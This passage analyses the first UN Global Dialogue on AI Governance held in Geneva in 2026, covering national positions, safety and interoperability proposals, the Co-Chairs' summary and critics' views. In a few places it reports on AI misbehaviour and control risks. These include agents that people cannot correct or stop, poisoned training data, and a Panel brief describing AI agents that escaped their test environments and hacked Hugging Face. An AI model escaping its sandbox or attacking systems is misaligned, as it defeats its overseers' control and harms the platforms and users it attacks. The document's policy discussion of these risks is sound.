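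Bengio went further than the report, calling the present path "seriously dangerous" and saying that governments needed to wake up. He made clear that this was his own opinion.

### What speakers asked for in the thematic sessions

Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, and Rashid Khan, co-founder of the software company Yellow.ai, chaired the session on opportunities and implications on the first afternoon. Doumba argued that poorer countries could not copy the way rich ones build AI and needed a different approach, including new ways to supply energy and to supply and reuse water. Khan asked speakers for working examples instead of more principles, according to the UN's transcript. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, gave one from his country's schools, which had first trained teachers and then worked with OpenAI and Google on a version of their tools that discusses a question with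 pupils instead of just answering it. The UN's environment agency wanted the next Dialogue's agenda to name the environment, which the resolution's seven topics do not mention.

Much of the meeting's discussion of AI divides concerned computing power, skills and money. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, pointed to a less familiar gap, the lack of capacity to oversee AI. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade led by UNCTAD, reports that developing countries need help evaluating systems, setting standards for buying them and reporting incidents.

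On the fourth theme, Switzerland spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. It told the plenary that AI governance must rest on human rights law and warned about arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Disinformation also came up elsewhere on the second day. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* describes an effort by European broadcasters and G7 partners to develop prototypes of safer AI systems.

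The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on the morning of 7 July, produced the most detailed proposals. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI chaired it. Bogantes Zamora proposed that governments work towards a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting. Each country would keep its own laws, but they would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing AI in many languages. Later they might recognise each other's tests and audits.

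Speakers disagreed about how hard this would be. A Japanese government adviser said that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from Southeast Asia showed far more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* that his company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found that the same word led to different obligations. "Transparency" in an international technical standard meant that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Both accounts could be true if governments agree on principles but not on what a company must do to satisfy them, in which case the shared vocabulary that Costa Rica wants would be only a first step.

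Views also differed on how similar the rules should be. An official of the EU's data protection authority wanted basic safety and ethical rules that apply everywhere, as in civil aviation. Brazil insisted on each state's right to set its own regulations. Pakistan warned that compatibility could end up binding everyone else to a few countries' rules, and said that a country cannot trust safety claims it has no means to check.

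Participants repeatedly raised incident reporting, although the resolution had left out the Advisory Body's proposal on it. An adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates pointed out that no country has a legal duty to tell others when an AI system fails, so the same failure can recur elsewhere before regulators learn of it. Latvia wanted governments to warn each other about poisoned training data. It had had to remove millions of articles by a disinformation network from the training data for a European language model. An Indian research centre called for reporting at every level, including by ordinary people. The colleague who was to present its proposal could not get a visa in time, so someone else read it out.

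### The most capable systems

The fullest treatment of frontier AI came from the lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate yearly assessment that Bengio also chairs. The writer divided the risks into three groups:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons
- malfunctions, including agents that people cannot reliably correct or stop
- effects on society as a whole, which researchers understand least

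The writer said that laboratory studies and real incidents now supported these concerns, and that more capable AI could lead to catastrophic harm if risk management did not catch up. The writer gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had recently drawn wide attention to cyber risks.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, focused on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It argued that safety requirements should rise with autonomy, as they do for self-driving cars, because an agent can do serious damage before a person intervenes. It cited ten principles that 100 experts had agreed on in Singapore in May. Workable tools already exist for some of these, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, but how to govern many agents acting together remains an open research question.

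Some requests went well beyond common terminology. France called for independent evaluation of models before release, and said that developers were already withdrawing some that they considered too dangerous. A Panel member from Australia's national research agency said that governments should set a risk threshold above which nobody may deploy a system. Britain offered the work of its AI Security Institute and of an international network it chairs for testing advanced AI.

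Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, objected to the emphasis on catastrophe. He argued that AI's most widespread harm so far was making people doubt what is real, and that other safeguards would fail if nobody could trust the evidence. He asked governments to create a working group on content authenticity before the New York meeting. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted incident reports to record who was harmed as well as which model caused the harm.

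### The major powers and the companies

The United States did take part, and its representative spoke on the second afternoon. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-generated transcript, gives her name as Katie Strickland. Her recorded remarks neither repeated the charge of overreach nor mentioned the UN. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, because companies, unlike governments, understand the technology's development. She offered to share American AI with partner countries, partly through bilateral diplomacy. Her remarks were milder than the February statement, but they left the Dialogue with no obvious role.

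China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance. He stressed every country's equal right to develop AI, promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to lower its cost, and invited delegates to an AI conference in Shanghai later that month. He also named a group of countries that cooperate on AI capacity-building as a channel for China's help to developing countries. Zambia, speaking for that group, asked states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that violate international law.

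Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission presented its risk-based rules as experience to share and backed the Panel's work. Some member states went further. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments must be ready to adopt binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI.

The part played by the leading AI companies is less clear. The United Nations had advertised the attendance of "AI leaders from the private sector", and Ressa said that people from industry sat on the Panel. The head of the US Council for International Business, which represents American companies, moderated the first day's discussion among governments and other participants. But no developer of the most capable models was a panelist in that discussion or spoke in the session on safety, though their staff may have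 attended. The businesses that spoke in the safety session included Infosys, the accounting firm EY and Credo AI, which sells governance software. Governments asked in that session for independent testing of frontier models, and the companies that would have to allow it gave no public answer there.

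## What critics expected and what they found, to December 2026

### Expectations before Geneva

A week before the launch in September 2025, the London policy institute Chatham House predicted in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) that the Dialogue and the Panel would be "mostly powerless". The obstacles it named were uncertain funding, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. The institute still thought the two bodies worth having, because they could set the agenda and perhaps produce norms that influence governments without binding them. It also warned that meeting only in Geneva and New York could create visa and travel problems for people from poorer countries.

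Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, hoped for much more. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they wanted governments to spend the first two Dialogues preparing a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework document with six annexes. These would include a common framework for testing frontier models, a declaration on information integrity and a mechanism for making national rules compatible. Governments would test the agenda in Geneva, then use the ten months before New York to build on whatever they agreed about. The plan's weak point was that governments were supposed to negotiate the annexes, although Camelli and de Mooij themselves described the Dialogue as a format without negotiations.

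Industry and civil society had narrower hopes. CCIA (2026) prioritized compatible rules because differing national rules raise costs, especially for small companies. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted a targeted agenda grounded in international law, a genuinely multistakeholder meeting, and better coordination among the many AI forums.

Camelli and de Mooij had warned that the first meeting must not be reduced to "two days of scripted national statements". The plenary did follow that pattern, with governments reading prepared texts under a three-minute limit, but the thematic sessions did not. The Geneva meeting produced no roadmap, and its formal product was the Co-Chairs' summary.

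### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting. They put attendance at more than 3,000, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which is well below the 4,000 that Tammsaar had announced on the opening day. They also observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, sets out:

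- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
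- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to look for compatible approaches.

These areas follow the four themes of the Geneva meeting quite closely, except on safety. The third theme covered both safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the compatibility of national rules. Compatibility appears in the fourth area of convergence, but safety has no area of its own. None of the four areas mentions frontier systems, loss of human control or independent testing before release, although France and others had asked for such testing in Geneva.

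The Co-Chairs may still have thought the subject important, since the list covers only points on which they saw agreement forming. Governments can agree that AI holds promise without giving anything up, but independent testing would impose costs on particular companies in a few countries, and the United States had argued in Geneva for voluntary cooperation.

The Co-Chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments would have to settle these differences to reach most of an agreement. Global Partners Digital points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. The next Co-Chairs must still take it into account.

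### Could so broad a meeting achieve anything?

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts at a closed discussion on 23 July had mixed but mostly favourable views of the Geneva dialogue. More than one called it the first real opportunity for governments of developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract and could not see what they would lead to.

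Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, put the complaint more strongly. They argued that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms under discussion, so the difficulty now was acting on the evidence. They wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that need more debate from harms that nobody seriously disputes, and to use those harms to set expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

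This criticism is a little unfair to the Geneva meeting, because resolution 79/325 gave that meeting nothing to decide and gives no meeting the power to enforce anything. The criticism applies better to the governments that wrote the resolution. Still, the four areas of convergence are too general to offer much evidence that the meeting narrowed any disagreements.

Costa Rica's proposal for a "minimal viable interoperability" is more specific. Chatham House endorsed it in August in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), arguing that governments could achieve it by 2027 because shared terms and comparable risk categories are technical rather than openly political. It imagined the Dialogue connecting existing initiatives and helping smaller coalitions of countries produce "translation keys" between their rules. But if the same word leads to different obligations in different rulebooks,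 as Infosys found, the work will be more political than Chatham House suggests.

In September, Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) defended the meeting in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. They said that 170 countries had found some common ground on how to begin governing AI, and asked the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, naming the OECD principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, companies' safety commitments from the Seoul summit and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Drawing on these would save time, but the first three came from forums in which most developing countries had no seat. A baseline built on them would invite Pakistan's objection that compatibility could bind everyone else to a few countries' rules.

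Other defenders put less weight on results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* argues that, for many of the countries behind the Dialogue, its value lies in legitimacy, because the UN is the only place where every country can take part. It compares the Dialogue to the UN talks on a tax convention, in which governments are trying to correct what they see as an unfair division of taxing rights under the OECD. Baerbock made a gloomier case at the AI for Good summit that followed the Dialogue. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports her saying that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and "we would never be able to build this again". At the same summit, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

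### Human rights and access to technology

The best evidence on human rights comes from the governments' own statements. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared these in *Dialogue as Governance* (October 2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China. Japan, Türkiye and the group of countries that cooperate on AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law.

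The Group of 77's statement confirms the finding. In it, the bloc called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. But it also described transparency, accountability, human oversight, respect for international law and safeguards against bias and discrimination as essential, and these cover much of what human rights groups want.

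The delegate who read out this statement represented Uruguay, whose own statement did invoke human rights law. A bloc statement normally contains only what all its members can accept. The omission may mean that some members objected to the phrase, or just that nobody pressed for it. It does not show that developing countries as a whole reject a rights-based approach, and Japan, a developed country, also left the phrase out.

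Much of the disagreement seems to be more between governments and other participants than between rich and poor countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement before the meeting. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that groups from across the developing world were calling for a "South-led AI paradigm" that would promote human rights and environmental sustainability along with development.

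The same two networks joined three other coalitions in writing the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. They asked governments to treat AI governance as "a fundamental human rights issue rather than solely a developmental one", nearly the opposite of the bloc's position. They also wanted the Co-Chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on specific uses, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The four areas of convergence include general support for human rights but no such prohibition.

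Human rights had its own theme at the Geneva meeting. Participants in a follow-up session on 8 July welcomed this but found the discussion itself weaker than they had hoped, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The Freedom Online Coalition, which had argued in the plenary for rules based on human rights law, has 41 member governments, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Support among governments was therefore substantial but far from unanimous.

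EJIL: Talk! concluded that neither human rights nor basic principles of governance would be the basis for a common understanding. It saw more promise in universal access to AI technology, combined with each country's ability to set conditions on that access, which it thought could lead to actual commitments. Governments raised this theme repeatedly, and it suits the UN's work on development.

They are probably right that governments would agree on access most easily, partly because they can do so without committing to much. Even the Group of 77 and China asked only for "voluntary financing options". The United States offered in Geneva to share its AI with partner countries, though partly through bilateral deals, so it could endorse wider access and still refuse to organise it through the UN. Governments may agree just as easily on child protection. The Center on International Cooperation's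 *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found that it stood out among the themes in the Co-Chairs' summary, and the G7's leaders had called in June for AI systems suited to the user's age.

Aneja and Gupta doubted that access deserved this priority. They objected to the assumption that more AI is desirable in itself, which they said keeps people from asking who profits and whether AI works in development projects at all. The Panel's example of eye screening in India gives them some support, since the screening's success depended on an existing health service. The Co-Chairs partly answer the objection by insisting on building capacity, "not access alone".

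### Who was heard

Civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions to the Dialogue, and more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta. But people who met in Geneva the day after the Dialogue complained that the UN had not made clear how these contributions affected the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative's summary of their discussions, *Governing AI Together* (2026). Some organisations said that they had had no chance to engage, and that certain consultations were "more monologue than dialogue". Of the 180 people who attended, 70 came from civil society and 19 from governments, so this is largely civil society's account of how it was treated.

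The Co-Chairs also attended and acknowledged shortcomings. López said that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged participants to organise to include them next time. She thought the regional consultations had worked especially well for this reason. Tammsaar acknowledged complaints that the organisers had not accommodated every member state, and mentioned efforts to fund travel for people who could not afford it.

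Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that works on internet rights, gave a keynote to ministers in the high-level governmental segment on 7 July (APC, 2026). But other organisations never got to speak, and the five coalitions behind the July read-out asked for a way for them to contribute too. They also asked the organisers to confirm speakers properly, announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead and help people get visas.

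The first two of these requests would cost almost nothing. Visas are harder because the host country issues them, and the 2027 host will be the United States. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay proposed a dedicated trust fund for participants with little money, similar to the one that supports the IPCC. The fund would also ease the funding shortage that Chatham House had worried about in 2025.

### The states and companies that build the strongest systems

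A White House adviser spoke on the second day of the Dialogue, so Aneja and Gupta are wrong to list the absence of the United States among its shortcomings. But they also described the United States as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue, and "peripheral" is fair. Tanner and colleagues describe the American participation as "at the working level", whereas China sent a minister.

Chatham House conceded in August that the Dialogue cannot impose constraints on the United States or China, and argued that it should concentrate on helping everyone else. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) was less willing to give up on the two powers. It acknowledged that neither seems keen to let an international body into its laboratories, but pointed out that nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953. Four years later the International Atomic Energy Agency was at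 work, because Washington and Moscow had each decided to accept being observed in exchange for being able to see what the other was doing.

This shows that rivals sometimes change their minds, but it doesn't address the Advisory Body's objection that AI, unlike nuclear energy, involves no specific materials that states control.

No developer of the most capable models spoke in the Geneva session on safety, but their leaders did meet governments elsewhere. In June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta joined the G7's leaders for a working lunch in France. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, a new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting in Geneva. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, but nobody from civil society. Stokel-Walker reports that an open letter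 protested this omission.

The companies gave their fullest answer at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how dangerous they are. Altman and Bengio both called for international systems for reporting AI incidents, which several speakers in Geneva had also wanted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for governments to evaluate frontier systems.

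The United States and China can each veto any binding decision by the Security Council. Kratsios told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It also reports that the two powers have made a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents. On this evidence, the governments and companies that matter most for frontier AI are willing to discuss its risks, but they have so far held their most serious discussions outside the Dialogue.

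### Preparing for New York

On 16 October 2026, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, became Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. That gave them 199 days before the meeting opens, compared with 248 for López and Tammsaar. They also have more to do, because they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings". The United States objected to this duty even after governments had weakened it.

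The common understandings are an input to the high-level review, but sources disagree about when it will take place. Tanner and colleagues say it will coincide with the New York meeting in May 2027, while Chatham House expected the new bodies' assessment in 2028. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs for a year from September 2027, so May 2027 is too early but a date in 2028 is possible. The Center on International Cooperation's November article gives the most specific date available, September 2027. If that is right, the Co-Chairs will have about four months between the New York meeting and the review.

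Several proposals concern the Panel, whose next annual report will inform the New York meeting. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a formal channel from the Panel into governments' negotiations before May, because scientists and diplomats now work separately. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the Co-Chairs use the Panel's findings to plan the consultations and the meeting. The Co-Chairs would not have to wait for the annual report, because the Panel has begun to publish short briefs. One in September described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

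A closer link would also have a drawback, because governments that depend on the Panel's findings have more reason to try to influence them. The Panel could be more useful if it wrote its reports differently. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records advice that it should state its members' disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them. The preliminary report kept to what all 40 members could accept, so diplomats learn little from it about the questions on which experts differ.

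The Geneva meeting took place beside AI for Good, a large summit with many companies, but the New York meeting will adjoin a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the United Nations. Technology executives may therefore have less reason to come. Guterres, who promoted both new bodies, is also stepping down after ten years, at a time that *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls critical for AI governance. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House sees a risk that it will become a lower priority for the UN.

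Governments can also take their proposals elsewhere. President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai in July, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), and 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, had 24 signatories by the end of June, including Costa Rica and El Salvador, two of the countries most active in the Dialogue. Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.
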